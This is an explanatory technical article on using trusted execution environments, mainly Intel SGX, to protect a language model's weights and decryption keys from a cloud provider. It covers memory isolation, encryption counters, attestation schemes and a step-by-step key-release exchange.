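# Trusted execution environments for model weights and keys on a host that does not own them

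## Why secrets on a rented machine are exposed while in use

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and administrator. It lets someone run a program on a computer that another firm controls while keeping the program's data secret from that firm. Server processors offer two kinds of TEE. An enclave, as in Intel's SGX, protects part of one application. A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), as in AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, one of several simulated computers that can share a physical server.

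Suppose a company wants to run a language model it has trained on a cloud provider's servers. The model consists largely of weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The company therefore encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the decryption key. While the encrypted file sits on the provider's disk, the provider holds only scrambled bytes. To answer a question, however, the server has to multiply the question (turned into numbers) by the weights, layer after layer, and ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers gives nonsense. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from a security firm and an AI developer, treats full decryption as a requirement.

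The server's memory must hold the key to decrypt the weights, and then hold the weights in readable form while the model runs. The key is easier to steal because it is typically only 32 bytes long, whereas the weights of a model with eight billion parameters fill about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A dishonest provider needs only to read the key from memory, because the encrypted weights are already on its disk.

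### What the host can do to a program's memory

The host is everything on the machine outside the TEE: the operating system, the software that manages virtual machines, the firmware and the people who administer them. Each of these has its own way to access the memory of a program running without a TEE.

The kernel, the core of an operating system, allocates memory to programs and keeps the tables that translate each program's addresses into locations on the memory chips. It can therefore map any program's memory into its own address space and read it. It can also attach a debugger, stop the program at a chosen instruction, or write the program's entire memory to a file. An administrator with full rights can make it do any of this. These functions don't require a security flaw, and engineers routinely use them to find out why software crashed.

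Cloud customers usually bring their own operating system inside a virtual machine, but the hypervisor, the software that runs and manages virtual machines, controls their memory much as an operating system controls a program's. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic use of this power to 2003, when Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed virtual machine introspection. A monitor outside the virtual machine reads its memory and processor registers, and can pause it for a consistent snapshot or catch each access to a chosen page of memory. The technique was meant for defense, since an intruder who has taken over the virtual machine's kernel cannot notice the inspection, but the customer cannot notice it either. Turning raw bytes back into meaningful structures was difficult at first, but researchers have since automated much of that work, and an open-source library, LibVMI,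 makes the technique widely available.

Firmware is the built-in software that starts before everything else, sets up the memory and loads the hypervisor or operating system. Someone who replaces it can load an altered hypervisor. On common server processors, part of the firmware stays active after startup, with more privilege than the operating system.

A technician with physical access to the server can also read and write memory without restriction and tap or alter the connections between components, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) lists monitoring the memory bus, plugging an attack device into a PCIe or USB-C port, and removing chilled memory chips among the simpler physical methods. Removing the chips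 works because they keep their contents for a short while after the power goes off, and for longer when chilled.

Disk and network encryption do not close any of these routes. Disk encryption protects data on a stolen drive, and network encryption protects data in transit, but software must decrypt the data in the server's memory to use it. ANSSI notes that even with both in place, a provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* calls the period after decryption an exposure window. If a model serves customers around the clock, its weights are exposed almost continuously, because the server loads them once and keeps them in memory. Large models also run on graphics processors (GPUs), so a second readable copy sits in the GPU's memory, where debugging functions such as memory dumps could reveal it.

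### Three parties, and two kinds of secret

The key owner is the party that owns the secret, here the company that trained the model. It wants the weights hidden from the provider and from the people who use the model. Users want their prompts and the answers hidden from both the provider and the key owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a provider that wants to assure the other two parties that it cannot read their secrets, which is a selling point. NVIDIA adds the concern that a customer's program may be malicious and attack the provider's cluster.

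One organisation can fill two of these roles. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside service might install a vendor's model in its own server room. The hospital is then both provider and user, so the vendor has to hide the weights from a customer that has physical access to the machine.

A system can protect a model's weights without protecting users' prompts, or the reverse. If the user's encrypted connection ends at the provider's web server, which decrypts the prompt and passes it into the TEE, the provider can read every prompt even though it cannot read the weights. A provider that runs its own model may let users encrypt their prompts all the way into a TEE while it keeps the weights in ordinary storage elsewhere.

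The two jobs also call for different checks. The key owner needs to know that the program inside the TEE never writes out the weights, and the user needs to know that it never logs the prompts. Unless the user can audit the program, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, they are trusting the model's owner. The damage from a leak also differs. A leaked prompt harms the person who wrote it, while every server running a given model holds the same weights, and the key owner cannot recall a copy once someone has taken it.

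### What a TEE is supposed to guarantee

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, defines confidential computing as protecting data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". By its definition, a TEE provides "a level of assurance" that outsiders can neither read nor alter the data inside and cannot alter the code. In its papers, the consortium aims to make access by the machine's owner economically or logically unviable, but does not promise to make it impossible. Keeping the code secret is optional, and the host normally loads the program in readable form, so the program must not contain the secret and the key has to be supplied later.

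The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly and not be malicious for the protection to hold. For an ordinary virtual machine, it includes the processor, the firmware, the provider's operating system and hypervisor, and the customer's own software. A TEE is meant to remove the provider's software from the TCB. ANSSI divides what remains into the manufacturer's part (the processor, its memory encryption engine and the firmware that the manufacturer signs) and the user's part (the software inside the TEE). A serious bug in either part can still expose the weights. ANSSI warns that, in practice, cloud providers often put their own software into the user's part.

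A threat model states which attackers a design must withstand, what they can do, and which attackers it leaves out. ANSSI considers four: another customer on the same server, a malicious administrator, a person with physical access, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. It reports that hardware vendors exclude the last two. In 2022, however, the Confidential Computing Consortium counted basic physical attacks as in scope and excluded only sophisticated ones. Its *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) is more cautious, stating that TEEs do not stop all physical attacks and that their security depends partly on the physical security of the datacentre. This is a problem for a key owner who distrusts the provider, because the provider runs the datacentre. ANSSI also doubts that TEEs protect against an administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and it advises customers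 not to rely on them with a provider they consider hostile.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and settings loaded into a TEE, a short value that changes if anyone alters a single byte. Attestation is how a TEE proves its measurement to a remote party. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, and the signed statement is called a quote. In the example, the company compares the quote with the measurement of the program it has approved, and sends the decryption key only if they match. Without this step, the company could not tell a TEE from an ordinary server whose owner claims it is one. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, a customer who moves to a confidential VM but skips attestation does not meet the definition of confidential computing. The Consortium's paper also notes that measurements mainly describe the program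 at launch, so attestation will not reveal an attacker who later breaks in through a bug.

Encryption alone does not guarantee freshness, which means that memory read back is the latest version written. Suppose a program allows five guesses at a password and keeps the count in encrypted memory. The host cannot read the count, but it can save the encrypted bytes before the first guess and restore them after each one. The old bytes decrypt correctly, so the program keeps allowing guesses. A design that guarantees freshness detects the swap. Processors differ in how well their TEEs resist such replays, and the Consortium's 2022 analysis treats replay and rollback as a grey area that some vendors include in their threat models and others leave out.

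### Why older tools and encrypted computation fall short

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs or decrypts data with them, without letting the keys out. It is well suited to guarding the company's key, but it has far too little memory and computing power to run a large model. The weights therefore have to leave it in readable form and enter the server's memory, where the host can read them. An HSM could at least release secrets only to a TEE with the right measurement, but ANSSI found no HSM on the market in October 2025 that could check a confidential VM's attestation by itself.

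A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip, usually on the server's main board, that records a hash of each piece of software as the machine starts and can sign the list. A remote party can use the signed list to check which firmware and hypervisor the server booted. However, the chip does not prevent that hypervisor, even if it is genuine, from reading a customer's memory. Cloud providers reuse TPM-style measurements as part of attestation for TEEs.

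Computing on encrypted data would remove the readable copy altogether. Under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) a server adds and multiplies encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can open. The Confidential Computing Consortium compared typical versions of these technologies in 2022:

| | TEE | Homomorphic encryption | TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps data secret in use | Yes | Yes | Keys only |
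| Protects code from tampering | Yes | No | Yes |
| Runs arbitrary programs | Yes | Partly | No |
| Can attest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Speed of computation | High to medium | Low | Not rated |

The Consortium exists to promote TEEs, and it cautions that the values vary by vendor and model. Recent measurements nevertheless support the low rating for speed. CKKS, the FHE scheme that most of this work uses, allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server must run a slow refresh called bootstrapping. The scheme can only add and multiply, so programmers have to approximate operations such as division and exponentials with long sequences of additions and multiplications.

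*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that processing an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments) with Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, took 94.5 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 GPU and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, the same work takes roughly two trillion additions and multiplications, which one H100 can finish in well under a tenth of a second. The 94.5 seconds do not include generating an answer. Llama-3-8B is also a small model, and the largest have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. The figures are improving, though. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366.4 seconds for the same model and prompt length on the same type of GPU, with different algorithms.

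Generating the answer adds further computation, because a model produces one token at a time and runs through all its layers for each. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) timed softmax, one of many operations in each layer, which turns a model's internal scores into proportions. Over 1,024 values it took 44.1 seconds in CKKS, and 22.2 seconds when they moved the division to a second encryption scheme. Multi-party computation, another cryptographic method, splits the data between computers that must not collude and that exchange messages throughout the calculation. Qu and colleagues cite one such system, BumbleBee, as running several hundred times slower than unencrypted execution on large models.

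Speed aside, these FHE systems would not protect the weights of the company in the example, because they leave the weights readable to the server, which on a rented machine belongs to the provider. Fan and colleagues encrypt the prompt, but state that their server holds the weights in plaintext and that they do not try to protect them. Yu and colleagues aim to keep the weights confidential from the user, but also assume that the server has them. If the weights were encrypted too, the largest multiplications in the model would combine two encrypted numbers instead of one encrypted and one readable number, which takes more computation.

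## How the first SGX enclaves kept the operating system out, 2013 to 2017

Intel published the design of SGX (Software Guard Extensions) in 2013. The first processors with SGX, the Skylake generation, came out in autumn 2015, according to *SGX Secure Enclaves in Practice* (Aumasson and Merino, 2016). An SGX measurement covers only the enclave, whereas a TPM's signed list covers all the software a machine has started.

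Intel's own account, *Innovative Instructions and Software Model for Isolated Execution* by McKeen, Alexandrovich and colleagues, describes 17 new processor instructions and an extra check on memory accesses, which together keep the operating system, the hypervisor and the firmware out of an enclave. Intel left some of the workings undocumented. In *Intel SGX Explained*, Costan and Devadas (2016) reconstructed much of what was missing from manuals, patents and what they call intelligent guesses.

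Under SGX, the operating system still does most of its usual work. It loads the enclave, schedules it, manages the page tables that translate its addresses, and handles all its input and output. The processor checks the operating system's decisions about memory and blocks any that would let other software read or change the enclave.

### Reserved memory and the table of owners

When the machine starts, the firmware sets aside one continuous range of main memory for enclaves. The processor then blocks all software outside an enclave from accessing this range, including firmware running in its most privileged mode. It also blocks devices, such as network cards, that can normally read memory directly. On the first SGX processors, a forbidden read returned all ones and a forbidden write had no effect.

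Most of the reserved range is divided into 4 KB pages. The operating system assigns these pages to enclaves, but the processor records each assignment in the Enclave Page Cache Map, a table that no software can read or change. Each page has an entry that shows whether the page is in use, which enclave owns it, at which address the enclave's code should find it, and whether that code may read, write or execute it. If the operating system tries to assign the same page to two enclaves, the instruction to assign it fails.

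The table has to include the address because the operating system still controls the page tables. Costan and Devadas give the example of a program with two routines on separate pages, one that reports an error when a security check fails and one that discloses a secret when the check passes. A malicious operating system could swap the two pages in the page tables so that a failed check leads to the disclosure, without reading or changing the program. Under SGX, the processor compares the address the program used with the address in its own table and raises a fault if they differ.

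The full set of rules depends on who makes the access and where the address leads:

| Access by | Address leads to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software outside the enclave | Reserved memory | Processor treats it as memory that does not exist |
| Enclave code, within the enclave's own address range | A page the enclave owns, at the recorded address and for a permitted use | Allowed |
| Enclave code, within that range | Any other page, including ordinary memory | Fault |
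| Enclave code, outside that range | Ordinary memory | Allowed, without protection |

The third rule stops the operating system from mapping the enclave's addresses to ordinary memory, where the host could read any secrets the enclave wrote. The fourth lets an enclave exchange data with the application that contains it.

The processor applies these rules when it translates an address, and keeps recent translations in a small cache to avoid repeating the work. A leftover translation could let other software skip the check, so the processor clears the enclave's translations whenever control leaves the enclave.

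These access checks, not encryption, keep the host's software out. Costan and Devadas point out that SGX encrypts data only on its way from the processor to the memory chips. Inside the processor's caches, enclave data is unencrypted, and only the access checks protect it.

### Creating, filling, measuring and starting an enclave

Only the operating system (or hypervisor) can issue the instructions that build an enclave from its program file:

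1. ECREATE turns a free page into a control structure for the new enclave. It holds the enclave's size, its address range and its settings, and no software can access it, not even the enclave.
2. EADD copies one page of the program from ordinary memory into a reserved page, and fills in that page's entry in the table of owners.
3. EEXTEND adds 256 bytes of the page's contents to a running hash, so the operating system has to issue it 16 times to measure a whole page.
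4. EINIT completes the hash and compares it with the value in a certificate that the enclave's author has signed. If they match, the enclave can run, and the operating system can no longer add pages to it this way.

The completed hash is the enclave's measurement. It covers each page's contents, position and permissions, as well as the order of the steps. If the operating system leaves out a page or swaps two pages, the measurement changes. A host can still build a different enclave with a different certificate, but the key owner will see the wrong measurement in the quote and can withhold the key.

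The enclave's author and the key owner are each responsible for part of its security. EADD records a page's position but not its contents, so if the author's build procedure skips EEXTEND for a page, the host can load any contents there without changing the measurement. The measurement also leaves out the enclave's settings, one of which turns on debugging and lets the host read and change most of the enclave's memory. The quote lists the settings separately, so a key owner who checks only the measurement could send a key to an enclave that the host can read.

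In the original design, EINIT also required a token from a special enclave that Intel supplied. Costan and Devadas found patents that describe this requirement as a way to restrict SGX to software authors who have a business relationship with Intel. They called this perhaps their most troubling finding. The operating system sees everything that goes into an enclave and could enforce any launch policy the machine's owner wanted, so they thought the requirement served Intel and not the owner.

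### How control enters and leaves

An application runs enclave code by issuing the EENTER instruction, which makes the processor jump to an entry point that the enclave's author fixed in advance. If the application could choose where to begin, a malicious one could skip a password check and run the code behind it. The processor also suspends debugging features such as breakpoints while the enclave runs, so a debugger attached to the application treats the whole run as a single instruction.

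Enclave code has the same low privilege as the application that calls it, and cannot operate the disk or network itself. This reassures the provider, because a malicious enclave has no more power over the machine than any other program. It also means the host handles everything the enclave sends and receives, and can read or alter it unless the enclave encrypts and checks it.

When the enclave has finished, it executes the EEXIT instruction to return control to the application. EEXIT leaves most of the processor's registers (its small internal storage slots) unchanged, so the enclave's code must erase any secrets from them before exiting.

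The operating system must also be able to interrupt an enclave, for example to let another program run. When it interrupts an ordinary program, it can read that program's registers, which might hold part of a key. With an enclave, the processor saves the registers in the enclave's own memory and overwrites them with fixed values before it starts the operating system's code. The application later issues ERESUME, and the processor restores the saved registers and continues the enclave from where it stopped.

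When an enclave tries to use a page that is not in memory, the processor must report the address to the operating system so that it can fetch the page. The processor clears the last 12 bits of the address, which give the position within the page. The remaining bits still reveal which 4 KB page the enclave tried to use, and later page-table attacks relied on this information.

### Encryption with counters and tags

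Access rules inside the processor do not stop a person from reading the memory chips or tapping the wires that lead to them, so Intel added the memory encryption engine, a hardware unit in the processor's memory controller. *Memory encryption for general-purpose processors* (2016) calls it the first protection of its kind in a widely deployed general-purpose processor. Intel's Gueron (2016) describes the design in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*. The engine generates new random keys each time the machine starts, and the keys never leave the chip.

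The engine works on blocks of 64 bytes. Each block has a 56-bit version counter, which the engine advances every time it writes the block. To encrypt, the engine applies the AES cipher to the block's address and version, and combines the result with the data by exclusive-or (⊕), an operation that flips a bit of the data wherever the other input has a one:

ciphertext = data ⊕ AES(key; address, version)

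AES produces only 16 bytes at a time, so the engine runs it four times per block, adding the part's number to the input each time. No combination of address and version recurs under the same keys, so writing the same value twice gives two unrelated ciphertexts, and an observer cannot tell that the value is the same.

This kind of encryption does not reveal tampering. If someone flips one bit of the ciphertext, the same bit of the data flips after decryption. The engine also computes a 56-bit authentication tag from the ciphertext, the address, the version and separate secret keys. When it reads the block back, it computes the tag again and compares it with the stored tag.

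The versions need protection too, because an attacker who could reset a version could bring back an old block that matches it. The simplest protection would be to keep all of them on the chip, but for 96 MB of data they take up about 11 MB, too much for scarce on-chip storage. The engine instead stores the versions in main memory in groups of eight, each with its own tag. That tag depends on a further counter, one level up. Those counters again form groups of eight with tags that depend on the next level, and so on, until the top level is small enough to stay on the chip. Gueron gives the sizes for a region of 128 MB:

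| Part | Size | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave data | 96 MB | Main memory |
| Versions and data tags | 24 MB | Main memory |
| First level of counters | 1.5 MB | Main memory |
| Second level | 192 KB | Main memory |
| Third level | 24 KB | Main memory |
| Root | 4 KB | On the chip |

The remaining 6 MB or so is unused space that keeps the parts aligned.

### What happens when the host puts back an old block

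Take again the program that allows five guesses at a password, and suppose that it runs in an enclave. The host's software cannot write to the reserved memory, so the host uses a device connected to the memory chips. To keep the example short, let there be only one group of versions between the data and the root, and let each counter go up by one. (The real counters step through a fixed sequence of values.)

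Before the first guess, the block that stores the count holds an encrypted 0, and its version is 7. The version group's tag depends on a root counter, which is at 40. The host copies the block, the version group and their tags.

The user now guesses wrongly, and the program writes a 1. The engine advances the version to 8 and the root counter to 41, and computes new tags for the block and the version group.

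If the host puts back only the old block and its tag, the check fails when the enclave next fetches the block from memory. The engine computes a tag with version 8, which doesn't match the old tag because that was computed with version 7.

The host can try again on a fresh run and restore the old version group as well. The version is then 7 again, so the old block matches it. However, the engine also checks the version group against the root counter, which is now 41, but the old group's tag matches 40. The check fails again, and the host cannot set the root counter back because it is on the chip. The real tree has three more levels in main memory, and a host that restores all of them still fails at the root.

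If any check fails, the engine discards the data and locks the memory controller. The machine then hangs until someone restarts it, which generates new keys. The host can therefore crash the enclave by tampering, but cannot restore it to an earlier state. Gueron estimates that an attacker who could restart the machine and guess again every millisecond would need about two million years on average to find a valid tag.

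To read one block, the engine may have to fetch six blocks from memory, but it caches recently used counters, which can reduce this to two. Gueron ran a Go-playing program on ten inputs, inside and outside an enclave, and found that it ran 2.2 to 14 percent slower inside, with an average of 5.5 percent. He chose a test in which the whole enclave fitted into the reserved memory and rarely exchanged data with the outside, so almost all of the slowdown came from the encryption engine.

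### Too small for weights

The reserved region had a default size of 128 MB. The counters and tags left 96 MB for data, which also had to hold the table of page owners, so the space enclaves could use is usually put at about 93 MB. All the enclaves on the machine shared this space. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 140 GB, roughly 1,400 times the space available. Gueron's design allowed for a region of 256 MB, which would still have been far too small for such a model. Intel later dropped the counter tree to protect far more memory.

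An enclave could be larger than the reserved region, because the operating system could move pages out to ordinary memory and back. To keep those pages secret and fresh, SGX had to make this much more laborious than ordinary paging:

1. The operating system marks the page as blocked, after which the processor makes no new translations for it.
2. The operating system interrupts every processor core that is running the enclave, so that each one leaves it and clears its old translations. It can do this once for a whole batch of pages.
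3. The processor encrypts the page, computes a tag over it and stores a new version number in a reserved page. It then writes the encrypted page to ordinary memory.
4. When the enclave next needs the page, a fault takes it out of enclave mode. The operating system finds the encrypted copy, and the processor checks its tag and version, decrypts it and erases the stored version number. The enclave can then resume.

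Erasing the version number ensures that the operating system can never load the same copy twice. It also adds encryption work for data that does not change, such as weights. An operating system can normally drop an unchanged page from memory because the copy on disk is still valid. With SGX, that copy becomes useless once the page is loaded back into the enclave, so the processor has to encrypt the page again each time it moves out.

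This is tolerable for a program that mostly works on a few pages at a time. A language model is close to the worst case because it typically reads nearly all of its weights for each token it generates. For the 140 GB model, that is about 34 million pages per token, and the reserved memory could keep less than 0.1% of them between tokens. If swapping one page for another took ten microseconds (an assumed figure, for scale), a single token would take almost six minutes. The enclave could avoid page faults by reading encrypted weights from ordinary memory and decrypting them itself, but it would still have to decrypt 140 GB for every token.

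A 32-byte key, by contrast, fills half of one block. An enclave that signs messages needs the key, a modest amount of code and some working memory. The host passes in a message and receives a signature, and the key never leaves the enclave. Costan and Devadas describe a service that processes confidential medical images. Users upload encrypted images and send the keys to an enclave, which decrypts each image, processes it and encrypts the result. The software that receives and stores the files runs outside the enclave. Such an enclave could also guard the key to a model's weights, but like an HSM, it would have to hand the decrypted weights to outside software to run the model at a reasonable speed.

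### What Intel left out of the threat model

McKeen and colleagues say SGX should prevent hostile software at any privilege level from reading an enclave, changing it undetected, using one enclave to reach another, or replaying an old state. They also include encryption to protect against people who probe the memory. They do not promise that an enclave will run, and the host can stop it at any time or refuse to start it. According to Costan and Devadas, Intel's threat model also excludes physical attacks on the processor chip, although Intel's patents describe measures to make such attacks more expensive.

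The 2013 paper does not mention side channels, which is its most important omission for a key owner. Gueron describes one side channel, in which someone watching the memory can see when the engine writes a block and at which address, but not what it writes. He states that preventing this kind of analysis is not an objective of the design, and repeats the point in his slides from January 2016. The research processors Ascend and Phantom disguised the pattern of addresses with a technique called oblivious RAM.

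The host can also learn about an enclave's secrets without watching the wires, because the enclave shares the processor's caches with other programs. When the enclave loads data, it pushes out some of theirs. A program that times its own memory accesses can tell which of its data has gone, and so roughly which addresses the enclave used. If the enclave looks up entries in a table according to the bits of a key, those addresses reveal something about the key. SGX does nothing to prevent this, so the enclave's author has to write code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. Intel had to do the same for the enclave that signs quotes, because, as Costan and Devadas note, a leak from it would give an attacker the processor's attestation key and completely compromise SGX.

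Unlike SGX, the research design Sanctum gave each protected program its own share of the main cache and its own page tables, so the operating system could learn little from cache timing or page faults. Sanctum did not protect against physical attacks, but its designers expected others to combine it with memory encryption.

Costan and Devadas concluded that a security-conscious developer "cannot in good conscience rely on SGX for secure remote computation". Their objection is strongest when the provider is the attacker, because the provider decides what else runs on the processor and when to interrupt the enclave, and both make timing measurements easier. Side channels tend to leak only a little at a time, so copying 140 GB of weights through them would be slow. A 256-bit key would leak much faster, and the first enclaves had room for keys but not for weights of that size.

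## How an enclave proves what it is running and receives a key

The key owner must send a secret to an enclave that is already running, over a connection that passes through the host's software. SGX first proves to the key owner that a genuine Intel processor is running the approved program. The proof depends on a chain of keys that begins inside the chip.

### Secrets fused into the chip

Every SGX processor holds two secrets in its fuses, which are memory that can be written only once. Intel keeps a copy of one, the root provisioning key, to support attestation, according to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation of a data-analysis product that uses SGX. The chip itself generates the other, the seal secret, so Intel does not know it. Intel's manuals do not fully describe the fuses, and this account of the seal secret rests partly on patents and a 2015 tutorial.

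Software cannot read the fuses. An enclave can, however, issue the EGETKEY instruction, which makes the processor compute a 128-bit key from the fused secrets, the enclave's identity and the version of the processor's microcode (its updatable internal software). The same request on the same chip gives the same key, even after a restart. SGX uses several kinds of key:

| Key | Depends on | Who can obtain it | Purpose |
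|---|---|---|---|
| Provisioning key | Root provisioning key only | Specially authorised enclaves on that chip, and Intel | Proves to Intel that the chip is genuine |
| Report key | Both secrets | One particular enclave on that chip | Lets that enclave check statements about its neighbours |
| Seal key | Both secrets | The same enclave, or the same author's enclaves, on that chip | Encrypts data for storage |

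Since Intel can compute the provisioning key of every chip, it can recognise its own processors over the internet. In the original scheme, an Intel enclave on the machine used this key to identify itself to an Intel server. The enclave then ran a protocol with the server to obtain an attestation key, the private key that signs quotes. It encrypted the attestation key under a key that depended on the seal secret, and the host stored the result. Only Intel's enclaves on that chip could decrypt it.

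A thief who obtained Intel's copies of the root provisioning keys could imitate the processors that hold them and sign quotes for enclaves that do not exist. The thief still could not decrypt data that real enclaves had sealed, because the seal keys also depend on a secret that Intel does not have.

### A hash of the code and a hash of the author's key

The processor records two identities when an enclave starts. One is the measurement, which Intel calls MRENCLAVE. The other, MRSIGNER, is a hash of the public key that verifies the author's signature on the enclave's certificate. All of an author's enclaves have the same MRSIGNER, so the certificate also gives a product number and a security version number. The author is supposed to raise the security version only when an update fixes a vulnerability.

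A key owner can base its policy on either identity. If it requires a particular MRENCLAVE, only that exact program can receive the key, and the owner must approve a new measurement after every update. If it requires a particular MRSIGNER, product number and minimum security version, the author's updates pass without further approval. But anyone who holds the author's signing key can then sign a program that writes the owner's key to disk, and that program will pass too.

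The company that trained the language model might accept this risk if it writes the enclave program itself and guards the signing key well. Users who want to hide their prompts from the company have less reason to accept it, because a policy based on MRSIGNER would let the company replace the program they audited with one that logs every prompt.

### How a report becomes a quote

Signing a quote requires a calculation too complex for the processor's circuits, so it is done in software, in an Intel enclave called the quoting enclave. The host passes messages between this enclave and the application's enclave and could alter them, so the quoting enclave must verify the application enclave's identity before signing.

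The application's enclave issues the EREPORT instruction and names the quoting enclave as the recipient. The processor then writes a report that contains both of the application enclave's identities, its product and version numbers, its settings (including whether debugging is on) and the processor's patch level. The application's enclave can add 64 bytes of its choice but has no control over the other fields.

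The processor computes an authentication tag with the quoting enclave's report key and attaches it to the report. Only the processor and the quoting enclave can obtain this key, so the host cannot forge a report or change one unnoticed. The quoting enclave checks the tag and replaces it with a signature from the attestation key. A party outside the machine can verify the signed report, which is called a quote.

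### From Intel's own service to certificates

Intel's first scheme used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a group signature. Each machine has its own private key, but a single public key verifies the whole group's signatures, so a signature does not reveal which machine made it. *OPERA* (Chen, Zhang and Lai, 2019) reports that each group contained millions of machines with the same type of processor and the same patch level. This anonymity protected the owners of personal computers from services that might track them.

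However, the scheme gave Intel a central role. The quoting enclave encrypted each quote so that only Intel's attestation service could read it. The key owner had to forward the quote to Intel and wait for a signed verdict, and Intel required a commercial licence for production use. Chen and colleagues point out that Intel could see who was checking the quote, both of the enclave's identities, and the 64 bytes the enclave had added. They proposed that Intel's service instead check an intermediate enclave, for example once a day. That enclave would issue its own attestation keys, and key owners could verify the resulting quotes without Intel.

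Intel announced its own alternative, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), in 2018. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) says that large companies and service providers wanted to build their own attestation services. Intel's *Orientation Guide* adds that many datacentres do not let their servers reach the internet, and that some customers did not want to leave trust decisions to a third party.

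Under DCAP, the quoting enclave generates its own attestation key. A second Intel enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, derives a signing key from the root provisioning key and uses it to sign the public half of the attestation key. Intel can compute the same signing key from its copy of the root provisioning key, and issues an ordinary certificate for it, in the X.509 format that websites also use. A verifier can then follow the signatures from Intel down to the quote:

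Intel's root certificate → certificate for the processor → attestation key → quote

The provider typically downloads the certificates in advance, along with lists of revoked certificates and current patch levels, and keeps them on its own server. Intel signs all of these files, so the provider cannot alter them. But it could hand out old copies, so the verifier has to check their dates or fetch the files directly from Intel.

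The two schemes compare as follows:

| | EPID | DCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the quote | Intel's online service | The key owner, the provider or anyone they choose |
| What Intel learns | Who is checking, which enclave and when, but not which machine | Which processors need certificates, but not which enclaves run on them |
| What the key owner learns about the machine | It belongs to a very large group | Which processor it has |
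| How Intel can refuse | By rejecting a customer or any single quote | By withholding or revoking a processor's certificate |
| How the provider can refuse | By not running the enclave or not passing on its quote | In the same way |

With DCAP, Intel also handed control over which enclaves may start to the machine's owner, which on a rented server is the provider. Costan and Devadas had criticised Intel's policy of keeping that control for itself.

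Intel's third-generation Xeon Scalable server processors supported only DCAP. Intel said datacentre customers had moved away from EPID to gain more control and rely less on Intel's infrastructure. It shut down the EPID service on April 2, 2025. Key owners no longer need Intel's approval for each attestation, but they still rely on Intel's certificates and on Intel to keep the root provisioning keys secret.

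### One key release, message by message

Suppose the company wants to send the 32-byte key for its weights to an enclave on the provider's server. Anati, Gueron and colleagues (2013), in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, describe an exchange that would work as follows:

1. The company sends the enclave a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The enclave generates a new pair of keys, one private and one public. It keeps the private key in its protected memory. It then hashes the nonce and the public key together, h = SHA-256(nonce, public key), and puts h into the free field of its report.
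3. The quoting enclave turns the report into a quote, and the host sends the quote and the public key to the company.
4. The company verifies the signature on the quote and then checks the measurement, the settings and the patch level. It also computes h again from its own nonce and the public key it has received, and compares the result with the h in the quote.
5. If every check succeeds, the company encrypts (or "wraps") the key for the weights with the enclave's public key, and sends it.
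6. The enclave unwraps it with the private key.

The host carries all these messages and can read them, but it cannot unwrap the key. It can block the exchange, and then the enclave does not receive the key. If the company leaves out one of its checks, however, the host may be able to obtain the key:

| Check left out | What the host can do |
|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Write a false quote on an ordinary computer |
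| Revocation list | Use an attestation key that Intel has revoked because someone stole it |
| Measurement | Run its own program in a genuine enclave and have it print the key |
| Debug setting | Run the approved program with debugging on and read its memory |
| Patch level | Run the approved program on a processor with a known flaw |
| Public key in h | Send a genuine quote with a public key of its own, and unwrap the key itself |
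| Nonce in h | Reuse an old quote |

A host can swap the public key without breaking any hardware or cryptography, because the quote it passes on is real. Fortanix, which sells SGX-based key management, warns developers in its documentation to tie whatever they exchange to the attestation report.

The nonce prevents the host from reusing an old quote to collect keys. An old quote contains the public key of an earlier enclave, and the matching private key normally disappears when that enclave stops. But if the host extracted the private key while the enclave was running, then without a nonce it could reuse the quote for as long as the other checks accepted it. A recent verdict from Intel's EPID service did not show that a quote was recent because, as Chen and colleagues note, the quotes contained no time and the service would put a new timestamp on an old one.

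The exchange does not prove to the enclave that the key comes from the company. The host could impersonate the company and give the enclave a different key, along with other weights to decrypt. This would not reveal the company's weights, but users might receive answers from the wrong model. To prevent this, the program's author can build the company's public key into the program and have the enclave accept only keys the company has signed.

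*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the verifier also belongs to the TCB. If the host can tamper with the verifier, it can make it approve anything. The company can run the verifier on its own computer, since Intel has shown that checking a quote does not require SGX hardware. The software can still have faults, however. In August 2026, Intel disclosed that its verification library for TDX could return too little detail for customers to check a platform's security (Intel, 2026).

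### Sealing and the return of an old file

An enclave loses its memory when it stops. It could go through the key release again at every start, but the company's verifier would have to be available each time. Alternatively, the enclave can seal the key, which means encrypting it under a seal key and giving the encrypted file to the host to store. After a restart, the enclave issues EGETKEY again to get the same seal key and decrypts the file. Seal keys depend on the chip, so an enclave that moves to another server can't decrypt the file and needs a new key release.

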